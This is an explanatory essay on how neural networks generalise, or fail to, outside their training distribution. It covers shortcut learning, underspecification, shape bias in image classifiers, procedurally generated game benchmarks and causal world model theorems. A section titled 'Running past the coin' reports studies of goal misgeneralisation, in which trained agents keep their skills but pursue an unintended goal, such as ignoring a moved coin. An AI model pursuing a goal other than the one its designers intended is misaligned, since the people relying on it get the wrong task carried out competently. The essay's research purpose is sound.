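# Whether machine-learned behaviour is flexible or brittle outside its training distribution

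## What counts as flexible, what counts as brittle, and how to tell them apart

In machine learning, generalisation is a trained system's ability to handle situations that differ from the ones it learned from. A flexible system keeps working when circumstances change, while a brittle one fails after a change that a person would barely notice. Machine-learned systems play board games, label photographs and write computer code as well as skilled people or better, but researchers have disagreed for decades about how much of that competence carries over to conditions outside training. They disagree partly about the evidence, but much of the disagreement comes from people using "flexible" and "brittle" to mean different things.

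A self-driving car uses a rule to turn each camera image into steering and braking. A rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next is called a policy. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the network's actions score well on a set of examples, and the weights normally stay fixed once the system is in use. The training distribution is the range of situations the examples came from, together with how often each occurred. If engineers recorded the car's examples in one sunny city, its training distribution might contain many dry junctions at noon, a little rain and no snow. A snowy street would then be out of distribution for the car, as would anything else that the recordings contained rarely or never.

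### Measuring the drop

The usual first measure is the generalisation gap. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it for reinforcement learning, the branch of the field in which a policy improves through trial, error and a numerical reward:

gap(π) = R(π, training situations) − R(π, new situations)

Here π is the policy, and R is the total reward it collects in one attempt, averaged over the situations in question. A driving policy that averages 90 points in the city where it was trained and 60 in another has a gap of 30.

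A small gap can be misleading. A policy that acts at random does equally badly everywhere, so its gap is about zero. If the second city happens to have wider roads, the gap may be small even though the policy copes poorly with whatever is new there. A policy that scores 60 at home and 55 away has a smaller gap than the policy in the original example but drives worse in both cities. Kirk and colleagues recommend looking first at performance in the new situations and using the gap as a supplement, for instance when a buyer cares more about avoiding surprises than about average performance.

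The gap also depends on whether the new situations come from the same distribution as the training examples. Other junctions in the same sunny city do, and so do new levels from the same video game level generator. When engineers train a robot in simulation and then run it in a real room, the distribution changes. A small gap on new situations from the training distribution is no evidence of a small gap on situations from a different one.

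### Three kinds of novelty

A block-stacking robot, an example from Kirk and colleagues, helps to separate the cases. If the robot has practised with red blocks and receives green ones, only the surface has changed, since colour has no bearing on how blocks balance. If it has to build an arrangement it never practised, or a tower of nine blocks after practising with at most six, it faces a new combination of familiar parts. A harder case, added here to their example, is a game in which some blocks earn points when touched and others end the round, and nobody tells the robot which. This is a new task with unknown rules, which the robot cannot work out from its skill at balancing. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games without instructions, contains tasks of this kind.

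A system can pass one of these tests and fail another because each requires a different ability. A network can handle a changed surface only if its output doesn't depend on the feature that changed, and training doesn't discourage that dependence if the feature never varied. When every block in training is red, "red" predicts "block" well. A cue like this, which gives the right answer in training but not in general, is called a shortcut. To handle new combinations, the network must have learned the parts separately enough to recombine them. To handle unknown rules, it must be able to gather information during the task and retain it. A policy can lack this last ability entirely and still be excellent at the other two. A system might also work out the rules of a strange game by experiment but misread the board after someone repaints the pieces.

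A neural network can handle some inputs it has never seen and fail on other, similar ones. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described an example to the interviewer Hoffmann in *Not on the Best Path*. In 1998 he trained small networks on the identity function, which returns whatever number goes in, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks handled some even numbers that were missing from the training set, but failed systematically on odd ones. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so a new even number is a new combination of digits that each occurred in training, whereas an odd number needs a final 1, which never did. The identity function and a rule that copies the input but always makes the last digit 0 fit the training set equally well.

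Other researchers use finer categories. In *Generalization in neural networks*, Rohlfs (2022) orders generalisation in six steps: new samples from the same population, new distributions, new domains, new tasks, new kinds of data, and problems that call for abstract knowledge. He expects performance to fall along this sequence. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes changes in what earns reward from changes in how the world responds to actions. These finer distinctions make it plausible that no single number will ever measure flexibility. Kirk and colleagues suspect that improving generalisation in some settings can even harm it in others.

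### Three ways of coping

Whatever the novelty, a trained system can deal with it in three ways. Take the car again, on its first icy road.

The training may already have covered icy roads. If the engineers simulated thousands of slippery surfaces, the fixed network brakes gently as soon as the road glitters, and only this particular road is new to the car. Robot engineers deliberately vary their simulations widely so that real conditions are more likely to fall within the range covered in training.

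The second way is in-context adaptation, in which the system uses its memory of recent events to change its behaviour during the task, while its weights stay fixed. For example, if the car's wheels slide when it brakes, it brakes earlier from then on. This is possible only if the policy receives the recent history as well as the latest image. Training on many different tasks can help a system learn a new one quickly, which is called meta-learning, and in-context adaptation is one form this fast learning can take.

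Finally, the car's computer may use the slide as a new training example and adjust the network's weights. When this goes on throughout a system's working life, without loss of earlier skills, it is called continual learning. One drawback, as Kirk and colleagues point out, is that anyone who has paid for an expensive safety audit of a network would have to repeat it after each update.

Test scores often don't show whether a system's training already covered the new setting or the system adapted to it. A zero-shot test gives the system no practice on the new task, but a system can still pass by adapting within its single attempt, because the formal definition that Kirk and colleagues use allows policies with memory. Tests of transfer and meta-learning usually allow several attempts in the new setting, so a system that looks brittle on its first attempt may look adaptable by its fifth.

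### The case for brittleness

Marcus holds the strongest version of the claim that learned competence breaks outside its training distribution, and has done so since those experiments with even numbers. He argues that neural networks interpolate well between training examples but extrapolate badly beyond them. *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything* attributes this to a "localism" in how training works, and gives the example of a driverless car that crashed into an overturned double trailer. The engineering professor Phil Koopman, whose analysis Marcus relies on, attributed the accident to a lack of training pictures of trailers in that position. A person would have recognised something big in the road. Marcus argues for an abstract rule, "don't run into big things", that applies to any object in any orientation. He proposes combining neural networks with symbol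 manipulation, the older style of AI in which explicit rules operate on variables, as x = y + 2 holds for every y. In a 2018 essay for the magazine Nautilus, he called deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, a terrific tool for perception but the wrong one for cognition at large.

The even-number result is easy to interpret because Marcus knew exactly what the training set contained, though it concerned tiny networks. Adding odd numbers to the training set would presumably have fixed that particular failure. One camp accepts this as an answer, but Marcus thinks it misses the point, because a person who has grasped "return what you received" needs no odd examples.

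François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, moved the argument from skill to the cost of acquiring it. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, observes that engineers can "buy" almost any level of skill at a fixed task, either with unlimited training data or with built-in knowledge. High skill in a chess player tells us that the person learns well, since nobody is born knowing chess. High skill in a chess program tells us nothing of the kind. He therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, "the rate at which a learner turns its experience and priors into new skills", where priors are whatever knowledge or bias a learner brings to a task before any experience of it. In schematic form, each task contributes

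skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the measure averages this over a stated range of tasks. Generalisation difficulty is high when the situations at test time are hard to foresee from those in training. Experience counts only information that is relevant and new to the learner, so a fast learner pays nothing for sitting through repetitions. The exact definition rests on the lengths of shortest possible programs, which nobody can compute in general, and in practice it works as a guide to designing tests. Not everyone accepts that it captures intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the proposal, grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence and doubts that the whole notion reduces to it.

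The definition comes with a scale of generalisation. Local generalisation means handling new cases from a known distribution, such as new photographs of cats and dogs. Broad generalisation means handling a whole field of activity, including situations the designers could not foresee. A robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would have it. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 Chollet thought that only humans and possibly some other animals were capable of this, and that deep learning had achieved local generalisation.

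His later textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, explains why. A trained network with fixed weights is in his view a static database that retrieves and blends stored patterns but cannot assemble a new procedure for a new situation. For example, a classifier with no sofas in its training data labels a leopard-print sofa as a leopard. He also cites his own ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Between 2019 and 2025 basic language models grew by his estimate about 50,000-fold, but their score on the puzzles rose only from 0 to around 10 per cent. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model that uses a great deal of computation to reason about each problem, scored 76 per cent at about $200 a puzzle and 88 per cent at more than $20,000. Chollet took this as the first sign of genuine fluid intelligence in a machine, though a wildly inefficient one.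 His criticism therefore applies to fixed responses and does not rule out flexibility in systems that adapt during the test.

The third name is Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now leads Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared a student of competitive programming who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever said current models resemble the first. He thought evolution may explain the human advantage in vision and movement. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and those are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, which suggests to him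 that humans have a better method of learning. He believes machines can have it too, but declined to say how. The argument is suggestive, but he gave no measurement, and "dramatically" could cover a wide range of values.

These three positions lead to different expectations. If Marcus is right, systems should keep failing far from their training examples, however large the training set becomes, until the architecture changes. If Chollet is right, the same network may fail when it answers directly but succeed when it can search or learn during the test. If Sutskever is right, systems may reach human skill, but only after far more practice than a person needs.

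### The case for varied training

The opposing claim is that enough varied training makes a network generally adaptable. In the modest version, training on enough cities, weathers and road surfaces leaves fewer real streets outside the distribution, and shortcuts stop working because the cues they rely on keep changing. The ambitious version adds that variety should lead a network to learn general rules, or procedures for working out during the task which rule applies, because no fixed response works for thousands of tasks with conflicting demands.

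For large language models, the claim became a belief in scale. As Sutskever described it to Patel, the idea was that more pre-training, the initial training on vast amounts of text, makes a model better at everything more or less uniformly. Supporters pointed to scaling laws, the regular improvement of test performance as models and data sets grow. Chollet objects that these tests largely reward memory. If he is right, the improvement is real but provides little evidence about how models handle novelty.

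Defenders of varied training can reasonably object that "the training distribution" is a vague term, and a comment on the forum post *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* makes the case well. Language models evidently combine features that never occurred together in any training text. If such combinations count as inside the distribution, it is unclear what would count as outside, and a critic can declare any failure to be "outside" after the event. The same vagueness lets a sceptic attribute any success to some forgotten page of training text. Chollet himself holds that nothing is ever wholly without precedent and that intelligence consists in recombining what one already has. The question is then how distant a recombination a system can manage, and with what resources. Answering it requires a test that fixes in advance what counts as new.

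### Why a failure alone proves little

Suppose a policy scores 90 on familiar levels of a game and 40 on new ones. The policy may be brittle, but the new levels may also be harder. People do worse on harder levels too, so without human scores on both sets, we can't tell how much of the drop is due to brittleness.

The system may also lack information that any solver would need. If a game's left and right buttons are swapped without any indication, and the first press decides the result, no policy can do better than guessing. Kirk and colleagues note that it is easy to construct problems in which generalisation is impossible without prior knowledge of the new setting.

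The test may also withhold memory. A policy that receives only the current image cannot discover that the brakes are weak, because it retains nothing from earlier images. A language model with the same weights may look rigid in one harness and adaptable in another, because the harness is the software that feeds the model observations, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, treat such cases using an old distinction from linguistics. Performance is how well a system does on a given occasion, and competence is what it could do under ideal conditions. In one of their examples, Lakretz and colleagues had found that people beat language models at making a verb agree with a distant subject in sentences with nested clauses. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training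 and feedback, while the models had received none. When he put a few worked examples into the models' prompt, they matched or outdid the human scores, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. A model can also fail because it has done too little computation. Huginn, an experimental model that can repeat its internal calculation a variable number of times, first filled a gap in a sentence about glow sticks and jars with the wrong noun, but chose the right one when it ran more repetitions.

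The phrase "ideal conditions" can be stretched as easily as "inside the training distribution", and someone determined to defend a system could use it to excuse any failure. The excuse is reasonable when someone has supplied the missing instructions, memory or computation and seen the failure disappear, as Lampinen did. This explanation hardly matters, though, to a passenger whose car hits a trailer because its designers left out the memory.

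### What a fair test needs

A fair test needs a baseline measured in people or animals on both the familiar and the altered form of the same task. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against what the philosopher Cameron Buckner called "anthropofabulation", judging other minds against an inflated picture of human competence. People make mistakes on nested sentences and strange puzzles, so a machine's score of 80 per cent is weaker evidence of brittleness if people score 75 than if they score 99. Animal baselines can also be misread, since an animal that ignores the mark on its face in a mirror test may recognise itself but not mind the mark.

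Practice has to match as well, but it is hard to decide what counts as practice. Chollet proposes fixing a range of tasks that both parties can learn and a level of skill that both can reach, choosing parties with similar priors, and comparing how much experience each needs. Sutskever remarked to Patel that a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, but added that his own ability to recognise cars was probably good enough for driving when he was five. There is no agreement on whether the ten hours should include those years of looking at cars, or the evolution of the eye. The practical course is to state the priors that a test assumes and keep to tasks where both sides plausibly share them.

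The tasks must also be absent from training. Chollet requires that they be unknown to the developers as well as the system, because developers who know the tasks can build in the solutions, and the test then measures the developers' ingenuity. By that standard, new levels from a familiar level generator test only local generalisation. Researchers can easily keep tasks out of a small network's training data, but they can't easily establish that a task is absent when a model was trained on much of the internet. Sutskever conceded that it is difficult to reason even about how such models rely on their training data. The clearest evidence about what carries over from training comes from experiments in which the researchers chose every training example.

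## How training data shape behaviour in new situations

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network correctly sorted new pictures that followed this pattern but did no better than guessing on pictures that broke it, because it had learned to use the object's position and ignore its shape.

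At least three rules fit the training pictures: go by the shape, go by the position, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Nothing in the data supports shape over the other rules, although most people who look at the pictures assume that shape is the intended one.

### Why training rewards any cue that works

At each step of training, the network receives an example and gives an answer, and a formula called the loss turns the error in that answer into a number. The training program then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The loss depends only on the answer, so if grass in a picture contributed to the correct answer "cow", the weights that connect grass to "cow" grow stronger, just as they would for horns. Reward works the same way in reinforcement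 learning, where a policy that presses the right button because of an irrelevant cue gets the same reward as one that presses it for a good reason. Some policies for the video game Pong, for example, follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

Training can favour a cue that works only in the training environment over one that also works elsewhere. Suppose a delivery robot has to choose between a left and a right door. An arrow on a sign marks the correct door, but the sign is dirty, so the robot's camera reads it correctly only 90 per cent of the time. In the training building, the correct door is also the better-lit one in 98 per cent of cases. A policy that follows the light makes 2 mistakes in 100, and a policy that follows the arrow makes 10, so training favours the light. In another building, where lighting is unrelated to which door is correct, the light-following policy would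 be right only 50 per cent of the time, while the arrow-following policy would still be right 90 per cent of the time.

Using both cues would make the network no more accurate in training than following the light alone. If the two cues err independently, they disagree in 11.6 per cent of training cases, and the light is right in most of these (9.8 per cent of all cases). The most accurate policy therefore always follows the light. Reading the arrow can make the network more confident when the cues agree, but it never changes the choice. So a network might extract all the information it needs for the new building and still fail there.

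More examples from the same building don't help either, as they only confirm that the light is right 98 per cent of the time. Examples from other buildings do. If a fraction *f* of the training cases comes from buildings where the light is uninformative, the accuracy of following it is

0.98 × (1 − *f*) + 0.50 × *f* = 0.98 − 0.48*f*

This drops below the arrow's 0.90 once *f* exceeds one sixth. (This calculation applies only if the robot can't tell which building it is in. If it can, it may learn to follow the light in one building and the arrow in the other.) Cleaning the sign would also work if the camera then read it correctly in more than 98 per cent of cases.

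Real data sets contain many such cues. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise each hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate, while learning rather little about pneumonia itself. Networks have also failed to recognise a cow on a beach, and labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Such links between object and background reflect the real world, since cows do mostly stand on grass, and Geirhos and colleagues conclude that making a data set larger doesn't remove them.

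They also point out that animals use shortcuts. In one experiment, rats seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls far better than their eyes should allow, until the researchers found that the rats were smelling the paint. The story is an anecdote passed on by word of mouth, but psychologists who study animals have long had to rule out such unintended cues.

### Networks with equal scores and different rules

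In the robot example, the shortcut scores better than the true cue on the training data, so even a perfect training procedure would select it. In the stars and moons example, shape and position both give perfect scores, so the data favour neither. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that this second situation is very common and that researchers had neglected its consequences. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on fresh data from the training distribution. Only some of these predictors may work outside that distribution, and the usual test can't show which.

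Factors other than the data then determine which rule the network learns. One is the network's design. Geirhos and colleagues used a network with a separate weight for every position in the picture. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere, could not have learned the position shortcut. Another factor is chance, because training starts from random weights.

An epidemic is a simple example that involves no neural network. In the standard model that D'Amour and colleagues use, each infected person infects β others a day at the start of an outbreak and stays infectious for *D* days. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/*D* per day. Early case counts can determine this rate, but not β and *D* separately. For example, the growth rate is 0.2 both when β = 0.3 and *D* = 10 and when β = 0.7 and *D* = 2. The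 two versions fit the early data equally well, but about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak in the first, and less than 5 per cent in the second. In D'Amour and colleagues' simulations, the predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude depending on the value from which the fitting program started. Epidemiologists avoid this by using other evidence, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus.

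To see whether the same thing happens in deep learning, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random elements of training. They were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, with an average of 75.9 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

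The copies also disagreed more about individual pictures. Two copies gave different answers on 16 per cent of ordinary photographs and on 51 per cent of the pictures in ObjectNet, a collection that shows household objects in unusual positions and settings. Part of that increase comes from the choice of objects, since the copies already differed on about 25 per cent of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

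All 50 copies did badly on pixelated images, and their common fall of 56 points is far larger than the differences between them. Underspecification explains those differences but not most of the fall, so training 50 copies and keeping the best won't produce a network that copes with pixelation. However, changing the seed explores only a small part of the range of possible networks, so the measured spread is a conservative estimate. A larger classifier, trained on 300 million images before ImageNet, did much better on pixelated images, scoring 55.5 per cent, but its copies still varied several times as much on them as on ordinary images.

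Differences between copies of a network may matter more in medicine, where a hospital will typically install only one. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies performed alike on pictures from familiar types of camera, but their performance differed on a type that was missing from training. In a similar test with photographs of skin conditions, accuracy on some skin types varied more between copies than overall accuracy did, although this evidence was weaker and the team called it exploratory. They also built 1,000 versions of a genetic predictor of eye pressure from mostly British data. A version's performance on other British people barely predicted its performance on people from other backgrounds (the rank correlation was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation).

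A developer who picks the network with the best ordinary test score is therefore choosing almost at random when it comes to behaviour in new situations. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for each behaviour that matters. They also found that networks that behaved better on the harder tests often scored no worse on the ordinary one.

### What image classifiers miss about shape

Object recognition is useful for studying shortcuts because researchers can change one cue at a time and give people the same task. In photographs, an animal's fur identifies it about as reliably as its outline. Geirhos and colleagues describe a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin, which standard networks classify as an elephant. They argue that texture was enough to do well in training, so the networks had no pressure to learn that a cat must also be shaped like one.

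An older experiment shows how such a cue can interfere. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) tested the classifier VGG-19 on 40 plain black silhouettes. The network's first answer was right for 12, and the right answer was among its first five for another eight. It did worse on white and red silhouettes. It recognised a black cannon, but when the experimenters coloured the same cannon red, its answers included "fire engine" but not "cannon".

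The problem persists in networks newer than VGG-19, which is long obsolete. In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a comparison of human viewers with more than 200 networks in the journal iScience. According to the dpa-AFX news report *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, the team altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes, some kept only a patch of texture without an outline, and others showed many small copies of an object side by side, which preserves the inner details but destroys the overall form. No network reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all conditions, and people did better whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone.

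In another experiment, the team filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named them easily, but most networks mislabelled them, classifying the outline of a cat or a butterfly as "crossword puzzle", "window screen" or "chain mail". Networks trained on both pictures and text came closer to human accuracy overall, but they lost this advantage when the overall form was disturbed or was the only cue. ABC Color's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos* (2026) reports Biyu He's remark in the journal that current models do not fully resemble humans, despite training on an enormous number of photographs taken by people.

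"Chain mail" is a reasonable description of a surface covered in crosses. When a picture contains evidence of two objects, the right answer depends on what the examiner wanted to know, and people may be better at guessing this. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, a 2026 study, helps test this explanation. Its pictures combined the outline of one object with the texture of another. Five leading networks named the object that matched the outline in 35 per cent of trials and the one that matched the texture in 27 per cent. People told to go by shape were right in 87 per cent. The two tests were not identical, because nobody can instruct such a network to attend to shape. But even if both of the networks' answers count as correct, they reach only about 61 per cent, so misunderstanding the question can't explain the whole difference.

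People also have relevant experience that the networks may lack, since children see cartoons, shadows and line drawings from an early age and a network trained on photographs sees few of them. Because of this difference, the comparison shows that photographs alone don't produce human-like use of shape, but it is weaker evidence about whether networks can learn it. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* (2025) offers encouraging evidence that they can. It compared standard training with a "biomimetic" regimen modelled on the way an infant's vision develops. The network trained on the biomimetic regimen relied much more on overall shape than the one given standard training, so the preference for texture depends at least partly on what a network sees and when.

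Networks also differ in how they process shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) describes a test in which the same set of image patches, arranged in two ways, depicts two different objects. A network gets credit only if it names both. Local texture can't separate the two pictures because their patches are identical, and with nine categories, random guessing would succeed less than 2 per cent of the time. The test covered 86 networks and, as the title suggests, revealed differences that other tests had hidden. It is therefore too crude to say that image networks ignore shape, even though none of the 200 in the iScience study matched people throughout.

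### When a high score doesn't travel

These altered pictures are artificial, and a user might care more about whether a classifier works on next year's photographs. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) argue in *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* that published scores are a poor guide to such performance. Their PLOS Biology article is a perspective piece with no new experiment, and its most striking figure comes from a 2020 study of camera traps, the automatic cameras that ecologists leave in the wild. A network trained on more than 3 million pictures from 18 American projects identified animals with about 97 per cent accuracy on pictures from its training domain, but its accuracy fell as low as 36 per cent on other data sets from the same region.

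A camera trap stays in one place, so thousands of its pictures can share one tree, one angle and one kind of light. Even three million pictures therefore cover far fewer places, and the place is what changes when someone else sets up a camera.

O'Shea-Wheller and Murray conclude from cases like this that a test score cannot guarantee performance in unconstrained use, because a test set is finite while distance, angle, background and passing wildlife can combine in practically endless ways. Test scores can also rank models wrongly. In a study of the posture of birds in flocks, the models with the best standard scores did not produce the most accurate results when researchers checked them by hand. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray want publications to state which images a score is based on and under what conditions it should hold. They also recommend tools that let prospective users try a model on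 their own labelled pictures.

This advice seems sound, but some of the article's claims go further than its evidence. The 36 per cent is the worst result among several data sets, and a handful of selected failures can't show that most or all measures of transferability are severely misleading. The article also says that a model trained on pictures of bottles or phones has no ability to identify examples outside the visual distributions it encountered. If that were strictly true, VGG-19 should have recognised hardly any silhouettes, yet the right answer was among its first five for half of them. (The authors of that experiment suggest that photographs taken against a bright light may have provided some practice, which again raises the problem of deciding what counts as inside the distribution.)

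Even a change in colour or contrast can make a model less accurate if that property did not vary in the training images. Harvard SEAS's *Evaluating how brains generalize* describes a study that recorded neurons in seven macaques as they viewed thousands of images. Models built on image networks predicted the neurons' responses well under familiar conditions. When the images differed in properties such as contrast, hue or saturation from those used to fit the models, the predictions were only about 20 per cent as good. Predicting brain activity is a different task from recognising objects, and the errors may have come from the simple formula that linked the network to the neurons.

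### What variety buys

Spandan Madan, the computer scientist who led the macaque study, believes that the usual emphasis on bigger data sets and better designs overlooks the diversity of the training data. In his doctoral thesis, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Biological and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that diverse training data lead networks to develop invariant representations, internal patterns that stay the same when something irrelevant changes. For example, a network that sees cars from many angles can develop a response to cars that doesn't depend on the angle, which may help it recognise a particular kind of car from an angle at which it has never seen that kind.

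Researchers can measure the effect with computer games, because a program can generate as many levels as an experiment needs. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a platform game called CoinRun for this purpose. The player starts at the left of each level, has to get past gaps, obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward for collecting a coin at the far right. They trained separate agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and one more on a practically unlimited supply, then tested all the agents on levels that none had played.

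Agents trained on few levels mastered them but did much worse on new ones. This generalisation gap shrank as the number of training levels grew, but it was substantial below about 4,000 levels and still visible at 16,000. The agent with an unlimited supply of training levels did best on new ones. A person who had learned to play a few dozen levels would presumably have little trouble with the next one, so the gap at 16,000 supports Sutskever's complaint about how much practice these systems need. A larger network also generalised better, as did agents whose training included techniques against memorisation, such as random changes to the images.

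The CoinRun results might have been peculiar to that game, so Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues created Procgen, a set of 16 procedurally generated games with different rules and appearances, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Agents memorised small training sets in almost all of the games, and in some they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. In many games, beyond a certain point, agents with more training levels also scored better on the training levels themselves. This is surprising, since a larger set is harder to memorise. The researchers suggest that a large set contains easy levels where agents can learn skills they need for the hard ones.

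In another of their experiments, agents met the levels in a fixed order and had to complete each one to reach the next. The agents advanced through the sequence and appeared to be learning the game, but tests on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing of general use. Many older video games also present their levels in a fixed order, which makes high scores on them hard to interpret.

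All these tests use new levels from the same generator, and generating more levels can't add a kind of variation that the generator never produces. Robot engineers therefore randomise friction and lighting in their simulations, and meta-learning varies the task itself.

### Running past the coin

The level generator for the video game CoinRun always put the coin at the far right. Getting the coin and reaching the end of the level therefore earned the same reward in every training level, however many there were. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin to a random place. The agents still jumped over gaps and avoided enemies skilfully, but they often ran straight past the coin to the end of the level.

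The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in the new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Agents trained in mazes where a piece of cheese was always in the upper right corner similarly went to that corner after the cheese had moved. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key, and keys were scarce in training. When there were more keys than chests, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for.

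The word "goal" may suggest more than is needed to explain the experiments, since a policy that moves right and avoids danger would behave the same way without representing any goal. The difference from ordinary failure still matters to anyone who depends on the system, because a policy that remains competent can carry out the wrong task to the end, whereas a broken one that falls into the first pit achieves little. The generalisation gap doesn't distinguish between the two, because neither earns any reward.

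Placing the coin at random in only about 2 per cent of the training levels reduced the error considerably. In the robot example, by contrast, more than one sixth of the training cases had to have uninformative lighting before the better rule prevailed. The difference is probably that the robot could not read its sign reliably, while the coin is plainly visible. The coin agent's two rules work equally well in ordinary levels, so even rare exceptions can make heading for the coin the better one. If only 2 per cent of the robot's training cases were exceptions, it would still be right 97 per cent of the time by following the light.

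Varying the right feature a little can therefore help more than varying other features a lot. But the experimenters knew which feature to vary because they had set up the ambiguity themselves. A developer with a million driving videos doesn't know which of many regularities the network relies on, and may discover one only after an accident. The developer can't prevent this by varying everything, because nobody can list all the features that might matter.

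### What an adaptable agent must have learned

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that could cope with every relevant change must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A collection of shortcuts would not be enough, however large. A causal model describes which variables influence which others, and how strongly. Unlike a record of correlations, it also predicts the effects of interventions. For example, a causal model of the weather would predict that pushing a barometer's needle down doesn't cause a storm, even though a falling barometer predicts one.

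In the theorem an agent observes some variables, makes a decision, and receives a payoff, or utility, that depends on the decision and on the state of the world. A shift σ is an intervention that changes the values of some variables, or a random mixture of such interventions. The agent's regret under a shift is the payoff that it misses on average:

regret(σ) = best achievable average payoff under σ − agent's average payoff under σ

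The proof makes several assumptions. The agent receives a description of the shift before it acts. Its decision affects the payoff directly but doesn't influence the other variables that determine the payoff, which describes a doctor diagnosing a patient better than one treating a patient. No single policy is best under all shifts, since otherwise the agent could ignore them. The most demanding assumption is that regret is low under every shift in a very large set. Under these assumptions, the agent's choices are enough to reconstruct the causal relations among the variables that matter for the payoff, for almost every possible environment. The reconstruction is exact when regret is zero and has only a small error when regret is small.

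A case much simpler than the general proof shows how an agent's choices can reveal its model. A lamp is on with probability *p* = 0.8, and the agent earns one point for correctly guessing whether it is on. An experimenter leaves the lamp alone in a fraction *q* of the rounds, forces it off in the rest, and tells the agent *q*. The lamp is now on with probability *q* × *p*, so the best guess changes from "off" to "on" when *q* rises past 0.625, where *q* × *p* = 0.5. An observer who sees only the guesses can find this switching point and calculate *p* = 0.5 ÷ 0.625 = 0.8.

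If the agent is slightly imperfect, with regret of up to 0.05 points a round, its switching point could lie anywhere between about 0.594 and 0.656, and the observer can conclude only that *p* is between 0.76 and 0.84. To find out whether a wall switch controls the lamp, the observer can fix the switch in one position and see whether the agent's switching point moves. With enough such interventions, the observer can map which variables influence which others.

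This result implies that no training method can guarantee low regret under all these shifts if the examples don't determine the causal relations and the learner has no other source of knowledge about them. The stars and moons are a small example, because the pictures are consistent with either shape or position determining the label. The theorem's converse is that an agent with the correct causal model has enough information to work out a good policy for each shift.

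A sequel by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), *General agents contain world models*, drops the restriction on what decisions can influence. It concerns agents that act step by step and pursue goals with several stages. It assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and that the agent can fully observe the current state and eventually get from any state to any other. If the agent achieves a wide enough range of goals nearly as often as the best possible agent would, an observer can work out from its behaviour the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Together, these probabilities make up a world model, an internal representation that predicts what follows from an action.

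The proof again relies on the point at which the agent changes its choice. Suppose that pushing a door opens it 70 per cent of the time, and the agent can choose between two goals for its next ten pushes: to succeed at most *r* times, or more than *r* times. A good agent picks "more than 6" over "at most 6", but "at most 7" over "more than 7", so an observer can infer that the door opens on roughly 65 to 74 per cent of pushes. With 100 pushes, the estimate is much more precise. Agents that can handle longer goals must therefore have more accurate models. The behaviour of an agent that only ever optimises its next step need not reveal a world model.

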